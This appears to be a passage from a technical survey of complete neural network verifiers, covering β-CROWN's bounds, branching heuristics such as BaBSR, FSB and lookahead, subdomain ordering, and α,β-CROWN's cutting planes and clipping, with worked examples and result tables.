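The proof assumes that the optimiser reaches the maximum, which 20 steps do not guarantee. Adam changes a multiplier by about the learning rate at each step as long as the derivative for that multiplier stays constant. In the two-neuron network with z1 = z2 = x, if β1 starts at 0 in the subdomain with z1 < 0 and z2 ≥ 0, it passes 0.5 at the twelfth step and the bound becomes positive. After 20 steps, β1 is about 0.83 and the bound is about 0.33.

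If both output weights are multiplied by ten, f = 0.5 + 10h1 − 10h2 is still 0.5 for every input. But the bound in the same empty subdomain becomes 0.5 − |β1 − β2 − 10|, which is positive only if β1 exceeds 9.5. Twenty steps again bring β1 to 0.83, which leaves the bound at about −8.7. More steps on the same schedule would not help, because the first step is 0.05 and each later one is 2% shorter than the one before. Together they add up to at most 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, so the subdomain stays open with no ReLU left to split.

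For fully split subdomains, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest a line search, which tries different step lengths along the current direction and solves the example just given. But a line search can get stuck too, because g has kinks. In the subdomain of property B with both constraints negative, start from β1 = β2 = 0. The linear function is 0.5 − x1, and every point on the edge x1 = 1 minimises it. If the optimiser picks (1, 1), where z1 = 2 and z2 = 0, the derivative points towards raising β1 alone. Improving on −0.5 requires raising both multipliers, so no step in that direction helps. Step lengths that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity are safer, because gradient ascent with such steps is known to converge on concave functions of this kind. The theorem thus holds with a suitable optimiser, but it doesn't cover the schedule used in the experiments.

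This rarely determines the outcome in practice. Wang and colleagues report that the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron. Their algorithm also stops without a definite answer if the list of open subdomains no longer fits in memory. Stopping the optimiser too early slows verification or leaves a property undecided, but it can't produce a false proof.

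Completeness also depends on the activation function. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a smooth function such as tanh stays curved no matter how many times its interval is split. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

### Comparison with other complete verifiers

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The verifiers below all use BaBSR's rule for choosing which ReLU to split, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds. Each cell gives the average time and the share of properties on which the verifier timed out.

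| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Lagrangian decomposition (BDD+) | 808 s, 20% | 506 s, 10% | 266 s, 4% |
| α-CROWN with occasional LPs (*Fast and Complete*) | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| Each ReLU relaxed with its linear layer | 382 s, 7% | 166 s, 3% | 190 s, 2% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |

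Lagrangian decomposition also uses multipliers, but only to make its solutions for the separate layers agree. It typically takes hundreds of iterations to approach the same LP bound.

Timeouts dominate these averages. If each one counts as an hour, β-CROWN's six timeouts on Base account for 216 of the 226 seconds in its average. The 94 properties it solved took about 11 seconds each, compared with about 110 seconds for the 80 that Lagrangian decomposition solved and 1,675 seconds for the 64 that the LPs solved. The averages therefore understate the speed-up because of the one-hour limit. Compared with the tighter relaxation in the fourth row, β-CROWN solved only one more property on Base and the same number on Wide, although it was faster on both. The figures for the other verifiers come from their own authors, so differences in hardware may also have affected the times.

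The number of subdomains explains much of the gain. On Base, β-CROWN visited about 510,000 subdomains per property on average, while the LP-based verifier visited about 1,000. The benefit of tighter bounds is easier to see on Deep, where few GPU runs timed out. β-CROWN needed 205 subdomains on average there, compared with 2,455 for *Fast and Complete* and 12,723 for Lagrangian decomposition.

Two further experiments used FSB, a newer rule for choosing splits. In the first, Wang and colleagues switched off the optimisation of α or β. On Wide, optimising only α took 149 seconds on average, optimising only β took 89, and optimising both took 78. On Base, optimising either one alone took about 163 seconds, and optimising both took 118. In the second experiment, they replaced the GPU with a single processor core. The average time on Base rose from 118 to 249 seconds, and the share of timeouts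 rose from 3% to 4%. The GPU run visited 26 times as many subdomains but solved only one more property. When a search tree grows exponentially with depth, even a large increase in speed may let the search go only a few levels deeper.

The β-CROWN implementation is now part of the α,β-CROWN verifier, according to the code page *β-CROWN*. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still describes branch and bound with β-CROWN on GPUs as the basis of the leading complete verifiers.

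### Stopping the search early

Branch and bound can be stopped at any time and still give a valid result, because the lowest bound among the current subdomains is a lower bound on f over the whole region. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier with a short time limit. They compared it with PRIMA and with SDP-FO, a GPU verifier from 2020 that uses semidefinite constraints. Both of those methods can get past the convex relaxation barrier, while β-CROWN remains subject to it in each subdomain.

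β-CROWN's advantage over PRIMA varied widely across nine networks, each tested on 1,000 images. On the four fully connected MNIST networks, β-CROWN certified between 8.4 and 19.2 percentage points more images. Part of this gain comes from a mixed-integer solver, which first used 80% of the time budget on these four networks to tighten the pre-activation bounds. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the share of certified images rose from 59.8% with PRIMA to 72.7% with β-CROWN, just below the upper limit of 73.2% set by PGD attacks. On three larger or CIFAR-10 networks, the gain was 1.7 to 3.3 points. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet there was no gain, because both methods reached the limit of 24.8%.

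The second comparison covers seven networks, most of them trained against attacks. The table gives the percentage of images certified. For the "β off" column, Wang and colleagues ran their own code without optimising β, to imitate *Fast and Complete*.

| Network | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β off | β-CROWN | Upper limit (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 43.4 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
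| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 32.8 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 39.6 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 39.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 57.5 |

All columns except SDP-FO's cover the same 200 images, so half a point is one image. β-CROWN certified one more image than PRIMA on CNN-B-Adv-4 and two more on CNN-A-Adv-4, while taking slightly longer. Adding β made no difference on CNN-A-Adv-4. Its largest effect was on CNN-A-Mix, where it added 8.5 points, although the runs with and without β may also have differed in how they chose their splits.

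The SDP-FO percentages come from that method's own paper and must refer to a different number of images, since 43.4% of 200 is not a whole number. This makes the 1.9-point lead on CNN-A-Mix weak evidence. A direct comparison of bounds on two of the networks is more convincing. For each of 100 random images, β-CROWN's lower bound on the margin to the runner-up label was closer to the value found by PGD than SDP-FO's was. β-CROWN took 3 minutes per image and SDP-FO took 178 on average, so β-CROWN was about 60 times as fast. Wang and colleagues' claim of a thousandfold speed-up refers to certification, where β-CROWN can stop as soon as every bound is positive. It took between 6 and 50 seconds per image there, while SDP-FO took more than 20 hours.

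On the MNIST network, a single LP certified far fewer images than any of these methods: 14.0%, even with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN. α-CROWN alone certified the same share in a fraction of the time, so most of the rise from 14.0% to 70.5% came from splitting. On CNN-B-Adv, the largest type of network in the table, β-CROWN found neither a proof nor a counterexample for 18.5% of the images.

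## Choosing which ReLU to split: BaBSR, FSB and later rules (2018 to 2026)

Tighter bounds let a verifier close subdomains after fewer splits, but the size of the search tree also depends on which ReLUs the branching heuristic chooses to split. The choice can't affect soundness, because the two halves of a split always cover the whole subdomain. But a bad choice can leave both halves as hard as their parent, which doubles the work.

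The two-neuron network from the section on α-CROWN shows how this happens. Both neurons receive the same input x between −1 and 1, and f = 0.5 + h1 − h2 is always 0.5. Before any split, the best lower bound is 0, because the bound replaces h2 with its upper line, 0.5x + 0.5. Suppose the verifier uses β-CROWN with the best slopes and multipliers and keeps the pre-activation bounds fixed.

- If it splits z2, the upper line disappears. Both subdomains get the bound 0.5 and close.
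- If it splits z1, the upper line of h2 remains. Both subdomains still have the bound 0, so the verifier has to split z2 in each of them.

The tree has two leaves if we split z2 first and four if we split z1 first. If we take ten copies of this network, each with its own input, and let F be 0.5 plus the sum of h1 − h2 over all copies, splitting only the z2 neurons gives 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. Splitting the z1 neurons first gives 4^10, or more than a million.

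### Strong branching

The most thorough way to choose is to try every split. For each unstable neuron, the verifier computes a lower bound for both subdomains that the split would create. It then splits the neuron for which the smaller of the two bounds is highest, because the property must be proved on both subdomains. Researchers in integer programming call this method full strong branching. Bunel and colleagues mention using the larger bound, or the product of the two, as alternatives.

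In the two-neuron network, splitting z1 gives a worst bound of 0 and splitting z2 gives 0.5, so strong branching picks z2. Strong branching is far too slow for a large network. Bunel and colleagues' smaller MNIST network has 1,226 ReLUs, and each LP takes 0.17 seconds. If all the ReLUs were unstable, choosing a single split would require 2,452 LPs, two per ReLU, and take about seven minutes.

Replacing the LPs with Wong and Kolter's formula, as BaBSB does for input splits, is still too slow, because it takes one backward pass for each possible subdomain and a network can have thousands of unstable ReLUs.

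### The BaBSR score

BaBSR therefore estimates the effect of every split from a single backward pass. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u and bias b, Bunel and colleagues define the score

s = | min( u/(u − l) · ν b, (u/(u − l) − 1) · ν b ) − u l/(u − l) · [ν]₊ |.

Here ν is the variable from Wong and Kolter's dual network and equals minus the coefficient of the neuron's activation in back-substitution. [ν]₊ is ν if ν is positive and 0 otherwise.

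The score estimates how much a split would raise the constant in the linear lower bound. Before the split, Wong and Kolter's relaxation gives the neuron the slope u/(u − l), so its bias contributes −u/(u − l) · νb. If ν is positive, the neuron also takes its upper line, whose intercept lowers the constant by −ul/(u − l) · ν. A split changes these contributions as follows:

- If z < 0, the activation is 0 and both contributions disappear. The bias part of the constant rises by u/(u − l) · νb.
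- If z ≥ 0, the slope becomes 1 and the bias contributes −νb. The bias part changes by (u/(u − l) − 1) · νb.
- In both cases, the intercept disappears, which raises the constant by −ul/(u − l) · [ν]₊.

The minimum in the formula picks the less favourable change in the bias part. BaBSR splits the neuron with the highest score.

Without a bias, the score is the intercept −ul/(u − l) times [ν]₊. The intercept is the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU, which occurs at z = 0. It is 1 for the bounds [−2, 2] and 0.75 for [−1, 3]. If both activations have the coefficient −1, BaBSR splits the neuron with the bounds [−2, 2]. If the coefficient for the neuron with the bounds [−1, 3] is −2 instead, its score rises to 1.5 and BaBSR splits that neuron. In the two-neuron network, z1 scores 0 because its activation has a positive coefficient, and z2 scores 0.5, so BaBSR correctly splits z2.

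One backward pass is enough to compute the scores because Wong and Kolter use the slope u/(u − l) whatever the sign of the coefficient. The pass computes ν for every neuron as it moves from the output to the first hidden layer. Each score then requires only a few multiplications with numbers the verifier already has.

### What the score leaves out

A split also changes the coefficients that back-substitution passes to earlier layers, and the score leaves this effect out. In Property A, both unstable neurons have a score of 1, and splitting z1 raises the constant from 0.5 to 1.5 in both subdomains. For z1 < 0, the lower bound also rises by 1. But for z1 ≥ 0, the linear bound changes from 0.5 − x1 to 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2. The larger coefficients cancel the gain, and the minimum stays at −0.5.

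Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that, in their datasets, the neuron's own terms usually dominate the improvement if the weights and biases within each layer have similar magnitudes. The absolute value in the formula is harder to justify because it can give a neuron a high score when the estimated change is strongly negative.

The score can also fail to distinguish between neurons. In property B, both unstable activations have positive coefficients and no bias, so both scores are 0. Bunel and colleagues warn that the scores are unreliable when all are close to zero, and suggest choosing at random among the neurons of suitable layers. They found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, whose matrix has the largest share of zeros, often improve the overall bound only slightly. BaBSR therefore leaves this layer out until the scores in the other layers are small.

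BaBSR's score also assumes that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged, which is a problem when neurons in a layer are strongly correlated. If several neurons have nearly proportional weights, fixing the sign of one narrows the bounds of the others and may determine their signs. On Bunel and colleagues' small correlated networks, BaBSR was among the weakest of the methods that split ReLUs. A variant that used LPs to update the bounds of one layer after each split did better.

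Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score also becomes less reliable after many splits. This would explain why BaBSR lost its lead on hard properties only for the smaller MNIST network. The larger network's LPs were so slow that they allowed at most a tenth as many splits. But the networks also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of splits made the difference.

### Filtered Smart Branching

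De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, combined the quick scores with a small amount of strong branching. Their rule, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), chooses a split in four steps:

1. **Score** every unstable neuron in one backward pass. FSB uses a modified BaBSR score and a backup score, which is the intercept times [ν]₊.
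2. **Shortlist** the neuron with the highest value of each score in every layer. This gives at most two candidates per layer.
3. **Bound** both subdomains of each candidate with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's method, and keep the higher bound for each subdomain.
4. **Choose** the candidate whose worse subdomain has the highest bound.

The CIFAR-10 network Base has 3,172 ReLUs in three layers. FSB therefore shortlists at most six neurons and bounds at most 12 subdomains, whereas strong branching could require bounding 6,344. Unlike the BaBSR score, the bounds in step 3 account for how a split affects earlier layers.

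As printed, BaBSR's score uses the smaller of the two estimated improvements, while the modified score of De Palma and colleagues uses the larger. This seems to contradict their statement that the modified score favours neurons whose split improves both subdomains. For a neuron with l = −2, u = 2, b = 1 and ν = 1, the estimated improvements are 1.5 for z < 0 and 0.5 for z ≥ 0, so BaBSR's score is 0.5 and the modified score is 1.5. The final choice still favours balanced splits, because step 4 compares the worse subdomains directly.

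Fast bounding methods made these extra computations practical. CROWN and the method of Wong and Kolter each take one backward pass per subdomain, while De Palma and colleagues' main bounding method ran 100 iterations for each subdomain added to the tree. A GPU can also process the candid splits for hundreds of subdomains in one batch. In De Palma and colleagues' implementation, choosing the splits took a negligible share of the total time.

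### Heuristics compared with the same bounds

A fair comparison of heuristics must keep the bounding method fixed. De Palma and colleagues did this with Lagrangian decomposition, testing BaBSR's rule, the modified score alone, FSB and a learned rule. They used the networks Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property.

Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar developed a learned branching rule by training a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. The rule takes the structure of the network being verified as input and falls back on BaBSR's rule when its choice seems unsatisfactory. De Palma and colleagues retrained the graph neural network for their bounding method but left out the additional training during verification because it had brought only a modest gain.

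Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subdomains and the share of timeouts.

| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 146,700, 20% | 524 s, 67,496, 11% | 234 s, 15,443, 4% |
| Modified score alone | 704 s, 125,989, 17% | 300 s, 38,477, 6% | 256 s, 13,573, 4% |
| Graph neural network | 634 s, 92,904, 14% | 275 s, 25,337, 6% | 88 s, 3,959, 1% |
| FSB | 546 s, 85,434, 12% | 247 s, 20,324, 6% | 32 s, 1,702, 0% |

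FSB was the fastest on all three networks and visited the fewest subdomains. Its lead over the graph neural network was modest on Base and Wide but large on Deep. FSB also needs no training. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that learned rules are typically tied to the kind of problem they were trained on.

On Deep, the modified score alone reduced the number of subdomains but increased the time. It tended to choose neurons in earlier layers, and in this experiment the verifier updated the pre-activation bounds of all later layers after each split. A verifier that computes most of these bounds only once, as β-CROWN does, avoids this extra computation.

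Wang and colleagues compared the BaBSR and FSB rules in β-CROWN. On Base, FSB reduced the average time from 226 to 118 seconds and the number of subdomains from about 510,000 to 208,000. On Wide, it reduced the time from 118 to 78 seconds. On Deep, BaBSR's rule already took only about 6 seconds, so a better rule could save little time.

Timeouts again dominate the averages. On Base, timeouts fell from six to three, which alone accounts for the 108-second difference. FSB's main benefit there was therefore solving three more hard properties.

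The two experiments can't be combined into one ranking, because different research groups ran them with different code and hardware. FSB's times on Base, 546 seconds with Lagrangian decomposition and 118 seconds with β-CROWN, can each be compared only with other times from the same experiment.

### Looking two splits ahead

FSB scores a split by the bounds immediately after it, so it can miss progress that appears one split later. In property A, the score would show no gain from splitting z1, although one more split completes the proof.

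Davis and colleagues therefore tried simulating two successive splits, a method they call lookahead branching. Their version for α,β-CROWN takes the 15 neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. For each, it splits the neuron, uses BaBSR's rule to choose a second split in both subdomains, and computes bounds after every split. This makes up to 90 subdomains for one decision. The final score of a candidate is

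S0 + 0.5 · S⁺ S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S0 rates the first split, and S⁺ and S⁻ rate what follows in its two subdomains. The fraction rewards balance: scores of 5 and 5 give about 2.3, whereas 9 and 1 give about 0.8.

Simulating so many splits takes time, so α,β-CROWN uses lookahead only for the first five rounds of branch and bound and then returns to FSB. A bad split near the root does the most damage because it affects every subdomain below it.

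Davis and colleagues describe FSB as the state-of-the-art heuristic implemented in α,β-CROWN as of 2026, and use it as their baseline. The results below cover true properties that α,β-CROWN needed branch and bound to prove. The times are averages over the properties each rule solved.

| Network | Solved, FSB | Solved, lookahead | Time, FSB | Time, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s |
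| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 107 | 107 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s |

Lookahead reduced the time by 8% to 22% but solved only two more properties, 413 instead of 411. The paper lists speed-ups of 15% to 24%, but most of these figures don't match the times printed beside them. Much of the gain came from the first round. With lookahead in that round alone, CNN-A-Adv took 11.9 seconds, only slightly longer than with five rounds of lookahead.

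The paper's largest reported gain, 57% more solved instances, comes from a different verifier, Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors. On the NAP benchmark, lookahead raised the number of instances that Marabou solved with BaBSR's rule from 30 to 47. With a lookahead depth of 4 or 6 instead of 5, Marabou solved only 36. On four MNIST networks, the effect of lookahead ranged from 3 fewer solved instances to 11 more.

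Whether lookahead saves time depends on how hard the instance is. One easy NAP instance took Marabou 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it. On a hard instance from another benchmark, lookahead took 7 seconds but reduced the total from 538 to 66 seconds.

The simulated splits can also settle the signs of other neurons. If z ≥ 0 holds in both halves of a simulated split, it holds in the whole subdomain, and the verifier can treat that neuron as stable. Marabou uses this information, which saved 33 seconds on average on one benchmark but did not change the number of problems solved on NAP. Davis and colleagues left it out of α,β-CROWN, calling it unsound with α-CROWN because narrower pre-activation bounds can make the output bound looser. A looser bound could slow the search, but it would not produce a false proof, because it is still valid and a sign proven in both halves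 is correct however the verifier computed the bounds.

### Which subdomain to explore next

A verifier also has to choose which open subdomain to split next. Like BaBSR, De Palma and colleagues' verifier picks those with the lowest bounds first, taking enough to fill a GPU batch. This rule is useful if the search may have to stop early, because the bound for the whole region can improve only if the lowest subdomain bound does.

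The order in which subdomains are processed doesn't change the total work for a true property, because every subdomain has to close, as long as the choice of split depends only on the subdomain. If the property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so a good order can save most of the work.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) designed the verifier Oliva for this case in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Oliva uses a subdomain's bound and its depth in the tree to estimate how likely the subdomain is to contain a counterexample. A more negative bound suggests a more serious violation. Deeper in the tree, fewer ReLUs remain relaxed, so a negative bound is more likely to reflect a real violation than a loose relaxation. One version of Oliva always explores the most promising subdomain. The other borrows from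 simulated annealing, a search method that often accepts unpromising choices at first but does so less over time, so that an early misjudgement does less harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems and report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, with the clearest gains on false properties. They say that ordinary branch and bound explores subdomains in the order they arise, but BaBSR and De Palma and colleagues' verifier don't do this. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, Oliva explores a subdomain with a bound of −2 before its sibling with a bound of −1.8, and a rule that picks the lowest bound first would do the same.

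*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 against 7) but proved fewer properties (284 against 364). Since the order alone doesn't change the work needed for a proof, the gap in proofs probably comes from other differences between the two programs.

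### Skipping several splits at a time

Ren and colleagues' verifier, BMiner, keeps FSB's scores but skips computing some of the bounds along a path through the tree. Bounds usually rise with each split, so many bounds along a path only confirm that the subdomain is still open. BMiner instead splits several high-scoring neurons at once and looks for the depth at which the bound first becomes positive.

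One version of BMiner tries steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 splits until the bound is positive, then narrows down the depth by binary search. A faster version extrapolates from earlier bounds. If the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after two splits, it has risen by 0.5 per split and should reach zero after eight, so BMiner tries a depth of eight next. Once BMiner has found the right depth, it adds to its list the subdomains with the opposite sign at each skipped split, so the proof still covers the whole input region.

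The method depends on the bounds rising fairly steadily. Ren and colleagues checked this in trees produced by α,β-CROWN. On four of five networks, at least 99.7% of the splits left the bound equal or higher. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the figure was 96.6%, but only 72.3% of complete paths had no drop. With fixed pre-activation bounds, the bound could not drop if the slopes and multipliers were optimal, so at least some of these drops probably occur because the optimiser stops after a limited number of steps.

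The version that extrapolates took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average. In the worst case, it overshot the right depth and took 16.7% longer. It also proved 373 properties instead of 364. The simpler version saved only about 4% of the time. Ren and colleagues ran these tests on a machine with eight processor cores, whereas α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from bounding thousands of subdomains at once on a GPU. BMiner's advantage may be smaller on a GPU because it must compute one bound before choosing the next depth on a path.

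## The α,β-CROWN verifier and its competition record (2021 to 2026)

α,β-CROWN combines the methods described so far in one program. It computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, improves them with the slopes of α-CROWN and the multipliers of β-CROWN, and chooses ReLUs to split with rules such as FSB. Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign lead the team that enters it in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Since the first version in 2021, the developers have added cutting planes, splits for activations other than ReLU, and a way to shrink subdomains.

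### One run from start to finish

According to Li and colleagues, the tool usually starts with the quickest method and moves on only if the property is still undecided.

1. **Attack.** PGD searches for a counterexample from a large batch of starting points. If it finds an input with f(x) ≤ 0, the run ends with the answer "falsified".
2. **Bound without splitting.** The tool computes a lower bound for the whole region, usually with α-CROWN. If the bound is positive, the run ends with "verified". Otherwise, the tool keeps the pre-activation bounds for the next stage.
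3. **Branch and bound.** The tool takes a batch of open subdomains, splits each in two, bounds all the halves together on the GPU, and discards those with a positive bound. It also attacks the subdomains, because a counterexample can be easier to find in a smaller region. Then it takes the next batch.

The third stage ends when no open subdomain is left or when an attack succeeds. If the time limit comes first, the verifier returns "unknown".

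For property A of the running example, the attack finds no value below 0.5 and the first bound is −0.5, so the tool has to split. The second stage settles property B by optimising the slopes, which raises the bound to 0.5.

A specification can also combine several conditions. If all of them must hold, as with the nine margins for the label 7, the tool adds each one to the list separately and must close them all. If only one must hold, the tool bounds the conditions together and closes a subdomain as soon as one bound is positive. The condition with the positive bound can differ between subdomains.

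Such alternatives let a verifier handle a property on a region that isn't a box. In control engineering, a stability condition often has to hold only where a function V is at most ρ. Li and colleagues enclose this region in a box and prove that at every point x in the box, either V(x) > ρ or the condition holds.

### When it splits inputs or calls a mixed-integer solver

For networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN halves input intervals instead of splitting ReLUs. Back-substitution has already produced a linear lower bound a·x + d for the box, and the usual rule takes the input with the highest value of

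|a_i| (u_i − l_i).

This is how much the input's term can vary within the box, and it takes almost no time to compute. For property A, the bound is 0.5 − x1, so x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0. The rule therefore keeps choosing x1 and needs only three boxes to prove the property.

For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the property to a mixed-integer solver. In this mode, according to the team's description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, α-CROWN supplies the pre-activation bounds. Tjeng and colleagues had computed these bounds with interval arithmetic and LPs, while α-CROWN can compute them on a GPU.

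### Cutting planes: GCP-CROWN and BICCOS

Cutting planes, or cuts, remove impossible combinations of values from a relaxation. β-CROWN can include only constraints on single neurons. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which can include any linear inequality, even one that links several neurons, by giving it a multiplier.

In the running example, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 on the square. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, adding γ(h1 + h2 − 2) can therefore only lower fA:

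fA ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ(h1 + h2 − 2).

Setting γ = 1 cancels both activations and raises the lower bound on the whole square from the LP's −0.5 to 0.5, the true minimum. This one cut therefore replaces both splits.

Finding useful cuts is harder. GCP-CROWN uses the cuts that mixed-integer solvers generate during their own search. The solver runs on the CPU while branch and bound continues on the GPU. The paper lists two limitations: the method is designed for ReLU networks, and a general-purpose solver doesn't exploit the structure of a neural network.

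BICCOS, added in 2024, derives cuts from subdomains that branch and bound has already closed. Suppose the search for property A has closed the subdomain with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one inactive neuron. The mixed-integer variables a1 and a2 are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so this condition is a1 + a2 ≤ 1. Combining this cut with the mixed-integer constraints h1 ≤ 2a1 and h2 ≤ 2a2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so fA is at least 0.5 in the rest of the square too, and no further split is necessary.

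Planet learned from closed subdomains in a similar way. A cut from a long path through the tree is weak because it rules out only one combination of many signs. BICCOS therefore estimates how much each split on the path contributed and tries to leave out the least important ones. It also searches several trees to collect more cuts.

### Shrinking subdomains with Clip-and-Verify

Even when the lower bound over a region is negative, it usually proves the property on part of that region. On the whole square, back-substitution gives fA ≥ 0.5 − x1, which is positive wherever x1 < 0.5, or on three quarters of the square. Ordinary branch and bound discards this information and bounds both halves of the square from scratch.

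*Clip-and-Verify*, which joined the tool in 2025, keeps the linear bound as a constraint. Any counterexample to property A must satisfy 0.5 − x1 ≤ 0. After a split at x1 = 0, no input in the left half does, so that half closes without a new bound. The right half shrinks to the inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1. There, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and their upper lines become 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

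fA ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x1 ≥ 0.1,

which completes the proof.

The shrinking step, relaxed clipping, uses a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 to tighten the interval of each input x_i. If a_i > 0, it sets every other input to the value in its interval that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves a·x + c = 0 for x_i. The result becomes the new upper end of the interval if it is lower than the old one. If a_i < 0, the same calculation gives a new lower end. For a single constraint, this yields the smallest box that contains every point in the original box that satisfies the constraint.

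A smaller box also tightens the pre-activation bounds, which β-CROWN normally leaves fixed because recomputing them takes too long. The tool stores the linear functions that define these bounds and recalculates only their minima and maxima over the new box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subdomain, while recomputing the bounds in full took 10 seconds.

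Constraints from ReLU splits work too, but they often cut a box diagonally. In the running example, z1 ≥ 0 removes half of the square, yet the smallest box around the remaining half is still the whole square. Complete clipping avoids this loss by bounding each important neuron directly under the constraint. With one constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of a single multiplier β. Its breakpoints are the values of β at which a coefficient a_j + βg_j changes sign, where a and g are the coefficients of the neuron's bound and of the constraint. The tool sorts the breakpoints and finds the exact maximum.

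With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. In its developers' test, this was about 880 times as fast as Gurobi limited to ten simplex steps, and about as accurate. But it can miss the best bound. For example, if z1 < 0 and z2 < 0, together they imply x1 < 0, so z3 = x1 + 1 stays below 1. Changing only one multiplier, however, cannot lower the old upper bound of 2.

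The following results are for problems on which α,β-CROWN splits inputs. Each cell gives the number of subdomains and the total time for the properties the tool proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
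| nn4sys (database and network tasks) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subdomains by 96% but verification time by only 27%, because each remaining subdomain took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it made verification slower. With clipping, the verifier proved one more property on acasxu and no additional properties on the other two benchmarks.

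Clipping mattered more on harder problems. Without it, the tool failed to verify the stability of a controller for a simulated drone within three days. Verification took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region of states was larger, only the version with complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subdomains.

The next table compares the additions on networks where the tool splits ReLUs. It gives the percentage of properties proven.

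| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

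GCP-CROWN's cuts raised verified accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on CNN-A-Mix but by only half a point on the MNIST network, which BICCOS later brought to within half a point of the upper limit. On the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, whose networks have millions of parameters, BICCOS alone added little, and clipping contributed most of the gain. CNN-B-Adv remains difficult, although the share of its images with neither a proof nor a counterexample fell from 18.0% to 13.5%.

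### Splitting other nonlinearities

A ReLU bends only at 0, so that is the natural place to split it. Other functions, such as tanh, have no such point, and if the input of a tanh lies between 1 and 3, a split at 0 changes nothing. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, which can split a function's input z at any value s, into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. It computes good values of s for each type of function in advance, and the verifier then looks them up.

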